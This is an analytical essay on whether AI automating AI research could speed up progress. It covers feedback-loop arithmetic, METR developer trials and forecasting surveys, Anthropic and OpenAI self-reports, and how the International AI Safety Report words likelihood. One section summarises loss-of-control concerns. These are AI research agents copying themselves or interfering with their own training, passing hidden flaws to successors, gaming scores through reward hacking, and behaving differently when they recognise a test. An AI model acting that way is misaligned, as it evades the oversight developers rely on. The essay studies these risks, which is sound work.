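Suppose a researcher wants to train models with less compute. They think of a new method, write the code, test it on small models, study the results and try the most promising versions at a larger scale. Most ideas fail somewhere along the way, so progress depends heavily on how many ideas a team can test and how well it chooses them. The feedback loop has four steps:

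1. AI systems take over part of this work. They start with programming and preparing data, where a computer can often check the results, and later move on to analysing experiments and deciding which ones to run.
2. The team tests more ideas in the same time and wastes less compute on faulty code, so algorithmic efficiency rises faster.
3. The company uses the gain to train a better model on the same chips, or to run more copies of the model it has.
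4. These better or more numerous AI researchers find the next improvement sooner.

Even a modest speed-up in the second step would have a large effect. The central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year. If AI doubled the pace of research, efficiency would improve threefold every six months, or ninefold in a year. With training compute growing 5x a year, effective compute would then grow 45x a year instead of 15x.

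AI can also help design better chips, but this feedback loop is much slower because manufacturers have to produce the chips, which can take years if they need a new factory. The fastest feedback would come from algorithms and training data, since a company can use a better training method in its next training run.

However, AI would create a runaway loop only if research kept getting faster. If AI tools made research twice as fast and then stopped improving, developers would make a decade of progress in five years. That would be a big change, but far less than decades of progress in a few years.

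### When does the loop speed up, and when does it fade?

Two numbers decide this in a simple model. Let *s* be how many times faster research becomes when algorithmic efficiency doubles. Let *h* be how many times more research the next doubling takes, since researchers usually find the easier improvements first. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × (h / s)

If *s* is larger than *h*, each doubling comes sooner than the last. For example, if each doubling makes research twice as fast and the next one takes 1.4 times as much research, each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. If research becomes only about 1.17 times as fast, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. The table shows how long a given number of doublings would take if the first took 12 months.

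| Number of doublings | Each takes 0.7 times as long | Each takes equally long | Each takes 1.2 times as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 20 months | 24 months | 26 months |
| 5 | 33 months | 5 years | 7.4 years |
| 10 | 39 months | 10 years | 26 years |
| 20 | just under 40 months | 20 years | 187 years |

The accelerating column never passes 40 months, because 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40. In that column, 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace takes a little over three years, which fits the sentence about decades of progress almost exactly.

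It also shows why nobody should take such figures literally. The last ten of the 20 doublings would have to fit into about five weeks, and no company could develop and test ten generations of training methods in that time. The loop would slow well before then, but it could still matter a great deal. Five doublings improve efficiency 32-fold, and in the accelerating case they take 33 months instead of five years.

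The slowing column shows that the condition Bengio and colleagues set is too weak. AI helps research there too, and every advance makes the next one easier to reach than it would have been without AI. Yet progress slows down, because the remaining problems get harder faster than AI gets better at solving them. For progress to keep speeding up, each advance has to help with the next by more than the difficulty grows, and this has to stay true for many rounds.

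None of the editions estimates *s* or *h*. The Interim Report found no sign that efficiency gains in language modelling were slowing, although it said that diminishing returns might set in soon. Past progress is hard to interpret because AI companies were also spending more and more on research. If keeping a steady pace took more and more researchers and experiments, improvements were already getting harder to find, and *h* is greater than 1. The model leaves out this growth in other resources, which could keep progress going even where the loop fades.

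### Waiting for experiments

The 2026 Report says that slow experiments, ambiguous goals and the need for human oversight could hold back the feedback loop. Slow experiments are probably the hardest to avoid. Bengio and colleagues point out that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model, but they leave open whether this would limit acceleration.

Computer scientists know this problem as Amdahl's law. The part of a job you can't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If a ten-week research project consisted of six weeks of programming and analysis and four weeks of waiting for experiments to finish, an AI that did the programming and analysis instantly would cut the project to four weeks. Research would go 2.5 times faster, and smarter AI couldn't make it any faster unless the experiments got shorter.

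This can cause an accelerating loop to slow down. Suppose each doubling of efficiency halves the time AI needs for programming and analysis, experiments always take four weeks, and each doubling takes 1.2 times as much research as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next five take about 10.1, 9.5, 9.9, 10.9 and 12.5 months. Progress speeds up at first, but then waiting for experiments takes up most of each project. The sixth doubling takes longer than the first, even though the team now finishes each project more than twice as fast.

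People who expect a strong acceleration can reply that experiments will get shorter. More efficient methods also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a team can run more experiments on the same chips. AI systems might choose experiments better than people do and stop the failing ones earlier. Researchers can also use scaling laws to estimate from small models how a large one will perform.

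That reply has some merit, but a team that tests only small models can miss methods that help mainly in very large training runs. Developers also want to know how a method works in their largest models, which keep growing. Since research and development already accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending, thousands of AI researchers with good ideas would soon compete for the same chips.

### Goals and oversight

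Tests of research ability usually have a clear task and a score. In a real laboratory, someone has to decide which problems are worth working on and what counts as an improvement. Bengio and colleagues mention these ambiguous goals among the real-world difficulties that test results don't capture.

AI research may still be easier to automate than most sciences. A computer can measure a model's training loss or its score on a mathematics test within the experiment, so AI systems can practise some kinds of AI research with automatic feedback. But lower loss doesn't show which skills have improved, and test scores can be misleading. The 2026 Report describes "reward hacking", in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. An AI system doing research might similarly find ways to raise a model's test score without making the model more capable.

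For now, people have to catch such mistakes, which takes time. According to Bengio and colleagues, a major uncertainty is how much human oversight automated research will need. The time spent on oversight matters more as the rest of the work gets faster. If people spend one day reviewing a 20-day project, the review is 5% of the time. If AI cuts the other 19 days to two, the same review takes up a third of the project, and a company that skipped it could finish 50% more projects.

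The same arithmetic explains why full automation matters so much. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can't go more than ten times faster, however good AI becomes. If they do a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. The largest gains could therefore come when AI takes over the last few human tasks, leaving experiments as the main limit. The International AI Safety Report describes the hypothesis that fully automated AI research could greatly accelerate progress, but it doesn't explain why the last few tasks matter.

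If these arguments are right, a moderate speed-up is much more likely than a self-sustaining acceleration. A moderate speed-up only requires AI to do a good share of the work, while a self-sustaining acceleration also requires that new ideas don't become too hard to find, that experiments keep getting cheaper and that people hand over most of their role. A burst of a few quick doublings would require less than that, and it could still leave governments with far less time than they expected.

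### AI that builds AI, and the loss of control

All three main editions connect AI research automation with *loss of control*, a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Under the 2026 Report's definition, regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree sharply about this risk. Some think loss of control could end in human extinction, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

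The Interim Report lists automating AI research among a few abilities that could "disproportionately increase" the risk. The others are exploiting software flaws, persuading people, and replicating and adapting without human help. The report says all of these abilities were still limited, but it doesn't explain why automating AI research belongs on the list.

The 2025 Report includes a table of ten abilities that could help AI undermine human control. One is "AI development", the ability of a system to modify itself or build other systems with greater abilities. According to the caption, this ability can enable others. For example, an AI system that is poor at hacking but good at AI research could build a successor that hacks well.

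The same chapter of the 2025 Report says that AI developing the abilities needed for a loss of control within several years can't be ruled out if progress is extremely rapid, but is unlikely if progress is slower. Automating AI research could be what makes progress extremely rapid, but the chapter doesn't make this connection.

The 2026 Report's table lists only seven abilities and no longer includes AI development, although its caption says the selection isn't complete. In the text, however, Bengio and colleagues report progress in abilities related to automating AI research, which they say "can accelerate loss of control scenarios". For details they refer readers to the chapter on capabilities by 2030, which covers faster progress but not how it could lead to a loss of control. Other passages in the report suggest several ways this could happen.

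One problem is a shortage of time. Bengio and colleagues warn that managing this risk could require substantial preparation, and the Interim Report left open whether the necessary safety research would take many years. In the accelerating column of the table, AI makes ten years' worth of progress in 39 months. A five-year safety project would then finish too late, even if it started on time and went well.

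The access that AI systems would need to do AI research is another concern. The 2026 Report names AI research and development, along with critical infrastructure, as a sensitive environment for AI systems to work in. It judges such environments by the importance of the systems involved, the resources an AI system can reach and the actions it has permission to take. An AI system doing AI research would probably rank high on all three, because it would work on the models behind many other products, with large amounts of compute and permission to run its own code. It would have far more opportunities to copy itself or interfere with its own training than a customer service chatbot has.

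AI systems that do AI research would also influence the systems that succeed them. Developers already use AI to generate training data and to replace some human feedback. The Interim Report relays the concern that such data could reduce meaningful human oversight and gradually amplify undesirable behaviour. If a model with a hidden flaw helps to train the next one, the flaw could carry over, and it would become harder to trace with each generation.

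People might not notice errors in AI research done by AI, because AI systems can learn to make wrong answers convincing. The 2026 Report describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Staff who review automated AI research could face the same problem with much harder material.

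The 2025 Report also describes a "passive" loss of control, in which AI doesn't need to resist people because they hand over important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque for meaningful oversight. Competition can push companies to delegate more than they otherwise would. The 2026 Report's chapter concentrates on AI that actively undermines control, but the passive form fits automated AI research well. A company could gradually lose track of how its newest models were developed because its staff approve results they no longer have time to understand.

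Automating AI research could also reduce the risk, since AI systems can do safety research too. The 2025 Report cites some evidence that AI already helps people give feedback faster or more accurately than they could alone. Bengio and colleagues describe work on *scalable oversight*, in which some AI systems supervise others. If safety research sped up as much as other AI research, people might have better tools by the time they needed them.

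But safety research may be harder to automate than capabilities research. Developers can directly measure whether a new method trains an equally good model with less compute. It is much harder to measure whether a model is safe, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The Second Key Update says it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm. Automated research works best where feedback is quick and clear, so it would probably speed up capabilities more than safety unless developers made a deliberate effort to prevent this.

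## What evidence is there that automation would speed up AI progress?

The 2026 Report calls the evidence on AI-assisted research automation "mixed", citing one benchmark and a forecasting survey of 18 people. An earlier section of the same chapter cites a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. All of this evidence concerns AI systems from 2025 or earlier. Much more has come out since, mostly from AI companies describing their own work. It shows AI doing a large and growing share of the work in AI research, but there is much less evidence that AI progress as a whole has sped up.

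### Six years of progress in two

The forecasts come from a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute and published in August 2025 (METR, 2025). Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the probability that effective compute (computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined) would grow in some two-year period before 2029 by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

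This test is very demanding. On the 2025 Report's figures (compute growing 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x), effective compute grows about 3 million-fold in six years. Both groups thought a big acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, so most of the extra growth would have to come from better algorithms. If compute grew 5x a year, fitting six years of growth into two would require algorithmic efficiency to improve about 350-fold a year, tripling every ten weeks instead of every year. If AI only doubled the speed of research, progress would fall far short of this.

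Bengio and colleagues use the survey to show that experts disagree about a dramatic acceleration "in the coming decade", but the last two-year period the question covers runs from the start of 2027 to the end of 2028. Someone who expects AI to transform research in 2030 should therefore give a probability near zero.

METR also asked for forecasts assuming that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' estimate rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, from 20% to 20.5%. The 2026 Report says that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%", which is confusing because this is only the superforecasters' figure and the Report has just put the experts at 20%.

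METR concludes that seeing AI succeed at such projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the two groups. The disagreement would shrink only because the superforecasters would move towards the experts, who would still think a threefold acceleration unlikely. The experts put the probability of that acceleration above 50% only on the stronger assumption that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Even then, some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

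A sample of eighteen people is too small to settle much. The median of eight answers could move noticeably if one or two people changed their minds. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, although several others had done research in machine learning. On some questions participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and METR saw signs that some had understood the terms differently. It would also be hard to tell who was right, because the question relies on a hypothetical panel that compares the economic value of models from different years.

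The Forecasting Research Institute has since run a larger survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, whereas Epoch AI found that forecasts for 2025 overestimated it. Expert disagreement also extends well beyond these surveys. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported on a July 2025 workshop in *When AI Builds AI*. According to the report, some observers think fully automated AI research is on its way, while others see AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

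### Two hours or eight?

The benchmark in the 2026 Report is RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems that METR also used in its study of time horizons. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents do better than people at "two-hour tasks" but have lower success rates at "eight-hour tasks". Since each problem takes a person about eight hours, the two figures are better read as time limits on the same problems. AI agents do better than people when both have two hours, but worse when both have eight.

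So people gained more from the extra six hours than AI agents did. This fits what Bengio and colleagues say elsewhere, that agents often lose track of their progress as tasks get longer. Good research depends on learning from one experiment to plan a better one, so a lead that disappears with more time is weak evidence that AI could do a researcher's job.

"Success rates" is also imprecise, because RE-Bench gives a numerical score for the quality of a solution. One participant in the forecasting survey put the average of the best human scores at roughly 1.4. Another pointed out that the benchmark has few tasks and that they don't change, so developers may unintentionally train their models for the test. A third thought the benchmark left out novelty and open-ended planning, which seem important for speeding up AI research.

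The 2026 Report relies on RE-Bench for evidence on this question. However, both groups of forecasters in its survey agreed that they would learn little about acceleration from an AI scoring above human level on that benchmark, partly because many of them already expected such a score by 2027.

The human lead at eight hours has probably disappeared on at least some kinds of problems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews results that Anthropic and OpenAI published with recent models. The models generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, in which the goal is to make a program or method more efficient, but they still have low pass rates on complex debugging problems. These are the companies' own tests, and the results are difficult to put on a common scale.

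AI has become very strong at research problems with a clear score, but independent evidence on open-ended research is scarcer and less favourable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and others in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, though a high rating doesn't show that an idea works. They also cite Trehan and Chopra, who found in 2026 that AI systems were weak both in *taste*, the ability to choose good ideas, and in carrying the ideas out. Similarly, METR's staff found that none of the new capability tests AI models designed for them were useful.

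### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Benchmarks usually test AI systems working alone. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether AI helps skilled people do their normal work. They recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve). The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

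The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The tasks were defined in advance, so developers using AI couldn't appear more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a popular code editor, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

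The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger reductions, 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning researchers.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

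- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they probably used it on tasks where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI tools were unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44% of the code the tools generated.
- The tools didn't use unwritten knowledge about how the projects worked.

This analysis was exploratory, and the sample was too small to measure each factor separately. It is still a reason to be careful about applying the result to AI research. Engineers who maintain an AI company's main training code may be in a similar position to these developers, but researchers also write a lot of short, new code for experiments. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

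The result also went out of date quickly. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant wrote that anyone still citing it in three months would be "making a mistake". He had also kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The 2026 Report cited the result about seven months after it came out, without naming the AI tools the developers had used.

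METR (2026) published a follow-up three weeks after the Report. The new trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial.

| Group | Estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
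| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, so this trial alone doesn't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks the estimates are probably too low, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

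METR considers it likely that AI now speeds these developers up more than it did in early 2025, but says its data are "only very weak evidence" for how much. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is also evidence, though softer. People don't usually turn down paid work to keep a tool that slows them down, although the original trial shows they can misjudge how a tool affects their speed.

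### Is faster work more valuable?

After these difficulties, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them about three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median answers to three versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

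The gap makes sense because people choose different tasks once AI makes some of them quick. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of two days. That is a large speed-up on the task, but if the display barely matters to the project and they would never have built it by hand, their research hasn't advanced much.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

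The trend in the answers may be more informative than their level. In the same survey, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. But developers in the 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so the March 2025 estimate may be too high, which is a reason to distrust the others.

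### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

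According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the work by this measure in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, but none of it was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

All these figures are self-reported. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate Claude models then rated how automated it was. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the index could be too high. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype.

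The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. A task counts only when it reaches AL4, so many tasks just below that level can cross it at once after a modest improvement. The task list also dates from July, so it leaves out work that staff did in February but had since dropped. The rise is so large that it is probably real, but it doesn't mean Claude became 26 times better at research.

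A high figure would serve Anthropic's commercial interest and support the political case its chief executive was making. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that, the week before, Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, which could make later versions of the index more credible.

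In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for "internal coding inference" (running AI models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and probably far less. The figure shows that OpenAI's researchers now use AI coding much more, but it doesn't measure how much of the research AI does or how much faster the research goes.

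Anthropic assessed speed more directly in its Risk Report of August 2026. It said AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is also a self-assessment, but it is harder to dismiss as promotion because Anthropic publishes much more impressive figures for other things.

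| What Anthropic reports | Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code added per engineer per day, 2024 to spring 2026 | About 8 times as much | Lines of code |
| Productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times as high | Answers from a poll of staff |
| Work that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% | Tasks, as rated by Claude |
| Speed of AI research, August 2026 | Faster, but not thought to be twice as fast | The company's overall judgement |

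### How can eight times the code give less than twice the speed?

These figures are compatible because writing code is only part of research. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times faster, research as a whole would go about 1.8 times faster.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, as the 2025 trial shows. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for tasks expected to take the same time, but they took 19% longer to finish. AI therefore made them about 24% more productive when measured by lines per hour, but 16% less productive when measured by completed tasks per hour. Becker and colleagues warn about this problem with other studies of AI coding tools, because AI can produce longer code that does the same thing.

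More code can create more work for other people too. Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its code, and human review of that code has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. More reviewers, or AI systems that people trust to review code, could relieve this, but computing power might be the next constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other work outside the final training runs took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. They also note that the one attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute had inconclusive results.

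The same reasoning applies to Claude's 26%. If that part of the work took no time and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic's research would go 1.35 times faster. The actual gain could be larger because AI also helps with most of the remaining 74%, or smaller if the tasks Claude leads are mainly ones that weren't delaying the research.

AI may also speed up one part of model development while the rest stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already run at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can make them at most twice as efficient. Similarly, if two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, AI could nearly eliminate the compute used by one of them and the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which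 progress speeds up for a while and then slows again.

Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might be narrow. Algorithmic efficiency could rise quickly while AI improved much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check. The effects on the wider economy would then lag.

### Are the feedback loops strong enough?

The most useful new evidence is a September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers who tried to quantify the feedback loop. They ask whether AI progress has become a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same.

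Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the result is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and take 6.5 as the effect of efficiency on that score. The condition then holds if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

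On these numbers, the feedback loop has about 60% of the strength needed to keep progress from slowing. The figures also fit the simple model with *s* and *h*. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which makes research about 1.5 times as productive (*s*), but the next doubling takes about twice as much research (*h*). So with no extra people or chips, each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before. Progress would slow, though much less than it would without help from AI.

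The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5x a year, for the initial training of small models, to 10x a year, for the whole process of developing a model. Research effort may be growing faster than 3x a year now that companies run many AI agents. The table keeps the 9% estimate and changes these two assumptions. The 5x in the last row is only an illustration.

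| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Research effort, growth per year | Gain needed per index point | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3x | 3x | 15% | 1.33 times |
| 3.5x | 3x | 13% | 1.22 times |
| 10x | 3x | 7% | 0.93 times |
| 3x | 5x | 23% | 1.84 times |

At 10x a year, the 9% estimate is above the threshold, so progress would already be sustaining its own acceleration. But 9% may be too high, because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and people have overestimated this before. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun, and even weaker evidence about whether it will begin soon. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback loops are getting stronger.

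Two of the authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, are similarly cautious in a note for METR (2026). They call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They discuss several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

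A related paper shows how much growth depends on full automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. In the model, growth reaches infinity within six years. This doesn't contradict the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Basil Halperin also co-wrote, because that paper estimates how strong the feedback is now, with people still involved in all the work Anthropic measured.

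### Does "mixed" still fit?

It was fair to call the evidence "mixed" in February 2026, although it was thin. The word no longer describes the evidence on whether AI speeds up parts of AI research. Programmers used to lose time when they worked with AI and now avoid working without it, models beat people on many optimisation problems, and one of the leading developers says its research is significantly faster. Each piece of evidence has weaknesses, but all three suggest a speedup. AI most likely speeds up research as a whole by less than a factor of two, an estimate that rests mainly on Anthropic's judgement of itself.

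"Mixed" overstates the evidence on the larger question of whether AI could cause a dramatic and lasting acceleration. No one has measured such an acceleration, and the best available calculation can give either answer, depending on which published estimates are used. Bengio and colleagues also use the phrase "minimal empirical understanding", which is still accurate for this question.

AI companies could provide much better evidence without giving away their methods. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Data on efficiency growth would be especially useful because it measures the results of research, regardless of how much code AI writes. If AI were speeding up research dramatically,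 efficiency growth should rise well above its past rate. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has, because compute estimates for models released since 2024 are too uncertain.

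## How confident is the report, and what do its words of likelihood mean?

The International AI Safety Report is fairly confident that AI will keep improving and that developers can keep adding computing power until about 2030. It is much less sure how fast AI will improve, and it rarely says how probable any particular speed is. It mostly uses words such as "could", "plausible" and "likely", and the chapters on future progress don't say what probabilities these words stand for.

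### Four kinds of statement

Most of the statements about pace fall into four kinds.

| Kind of statement | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare possibility | Physical limits may slow the improvement of individual chips this decade | New techniques may allow much larger training runs | AI could reach research-level performance in specialised sciences within a few years |
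| View of some experts | A shortage of good online text could slow scaling by 2030 | Scaling will remain the key ingredient of progress | Current training techniques will plateau |
| Projection if trends continue | 40 to 100 times more training compute by the end of 2026 | 10,000 times more training compute by 2030 | AI completes software tasks that take people days by 2030 |
| Numerical probability | None | None | 20% or 8% for six years of progress in two |

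The chapters on future progress in the first two editions contain no numerical probabilities. The 2026 chapter has several, but they all come from surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute ran or helped to run, not from the report's writers.

A claim that something could happen is very hard to prove wrong. If AI systems haven't reached research-level performance by 2030, it may still have been true that they could have. Events can at least rule out a scenario with a date, as they already have for the OECD's "stalls" scenario in software. But the 2026 software results don't show that Bengio and colleagues were wrong to call a stall plausible beforehand.

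The 2026 Report compares the previous edition's range with what happened and concludes that developments since January 2025 "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" in that edition. This judgement had no fixed standard because "rapid" was undefined, and a slow year would have fitted the earlier range just as well.

A statement that some experts hold a view is true if a few of them hold it, even if the view itself turns out to be wrong. Readers can't always easily check who those experts are. The 2026 Report's passage on the main disagreement gives two references for the view that progress will accelerate, but none for the view that it will plateau.

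Projections that depend on a trend continuing look more precise, but several are little more than arithmetic. If compute keeps growing fourfold every year, the 10,000-fold increase follows automatically. The uncertain part is whether the trend will continue. For the software projection, the full calculation would be:

P(days-long tasks by 2030) = P(trend holds) × P(tasks if it holds) + P(trend breaks) × P(tasks if it breaks)

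The International AI Safety Report covers only the case in which the trend holds, and doesn't estimate how probable that case is. If the trend does hold, the probability that AI systems will be able to do days-long tasks is close to 1. The report calls continued exponential growth in compute, algorithms and data "technically feasible", which means that developers could achieve it but might not.

A trend can also speed up. Suppose, for illustration, that the trend has a 60% chance of holding, a 20% chance of speeding up and a 20% chance of slowing so much that AI can't do days-long tasks by 2030. The probability that AI can do such tasks by then would be 80%. Doubts about whether a trend will hold therefore don't always make its result less likely.

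A conditional projection can be proved wrong only if the trend holds and the predicted result doesn't follow. For example, AI systems might keep improving on METR's software tests at the same rate and still fail at real projects that take people days.

Numerical probabilities are the easiest to score, although a single outcome rarely settles much. The AI experts' median probability for six years of progress in two before 2029 was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Someone who starts out trusting both groups equally could update like this:

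- If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.92/0.80 = 1.15. They now have a 53% chance of being the better guide.
- If it does happen, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of 0.20/0.08 = 2.5, which gives them a 71% chance.

It would take dozens of similar questions to show which group forecasts AI progress better.

### What does "likely" mean?

The International AI Safety Report also calls some developments "likely" without giving a probability. It uses the word more readily about resources than about abilities, and its wording is weakest on the speed of progress, which is what governments most need to know about. The 2025 Report calls further exponential growth in training resources "likely feasible" and says problems with chip supply can "likely be overcome". It also says current training approaches will "likely extend model capabilities",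 but notes that researchers heavily debate by how much.

The Interim Report's glossary defines AI risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it doesn't define any of the words the report uses for probability. The chapter on future capabilities in the 2025 Report opens with 11 key definitions, none of which is for a word of likelihood. The corresponding chapter of the 2026 Report doesn't define words of likelihood either.

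The IPCC, the intergovernmental climate panel, handles this very differently. Its guidance gives its authors a scale that ties words of likelihood to ranges of probability. The comparison is natural because Bengio names the panel as an inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website. The table applies part of the IPCC's scale to statements about AI.

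| IPCC term | Probability | Comparable statement about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | 66–100% | Further exponential growth in training resources is "likely feasible" (2025 Report) |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | It is "more likely" that today's pace of scaling becomes infeasible after the 2020s (2025 Report) |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | AI has a 50% chance of scoring 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 (2026 Report) |
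| Unlikely | 0–33% | Sudden large jumps in performance are "unlikely but cannot be ruled out" (2025 Report) |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Superforecasters give an 8% chance of six years of progress in two (2026 Report) |

The 2026 Report's executive summary calls a dramatic acceleration by 2030 "plausible", a word that isn't on the IPCC's likelihood scale. On that scale, a threefold acceleration before 2029 would be "unlikely" given the experts' 20% probability, and "very unlikely" given the superforecasters' 8%. These descriptions are compatible, because an unlikely event can still be plausible, and the summary covers a longer period and doesn't define "dramatic". But someone who reads only the summary could easily infer a much higher probability than the forecasters gave.

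The comparison is a little unfair, since climate scientists have physical models and long records of measurements. Bengio writes in the Interim Report that there is no agreed method for predicting the pace of AI advances. The IPCC doesn't put probabilities on everything either. Future emissions depend on human choices, so it describes several emissions scenarios without saying how probable each one is, then estimates how much warming would follow in each.

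The International AI Safety Report could do the same by giving the likelihood of certain abilities within each of the OECD's four scenarios, without assigning probabilities to the scenarios themselves. For example, it could estimate how likely it is that an AI system could run a month-long research project by 2030 if compute and investment keep growing at current rates.

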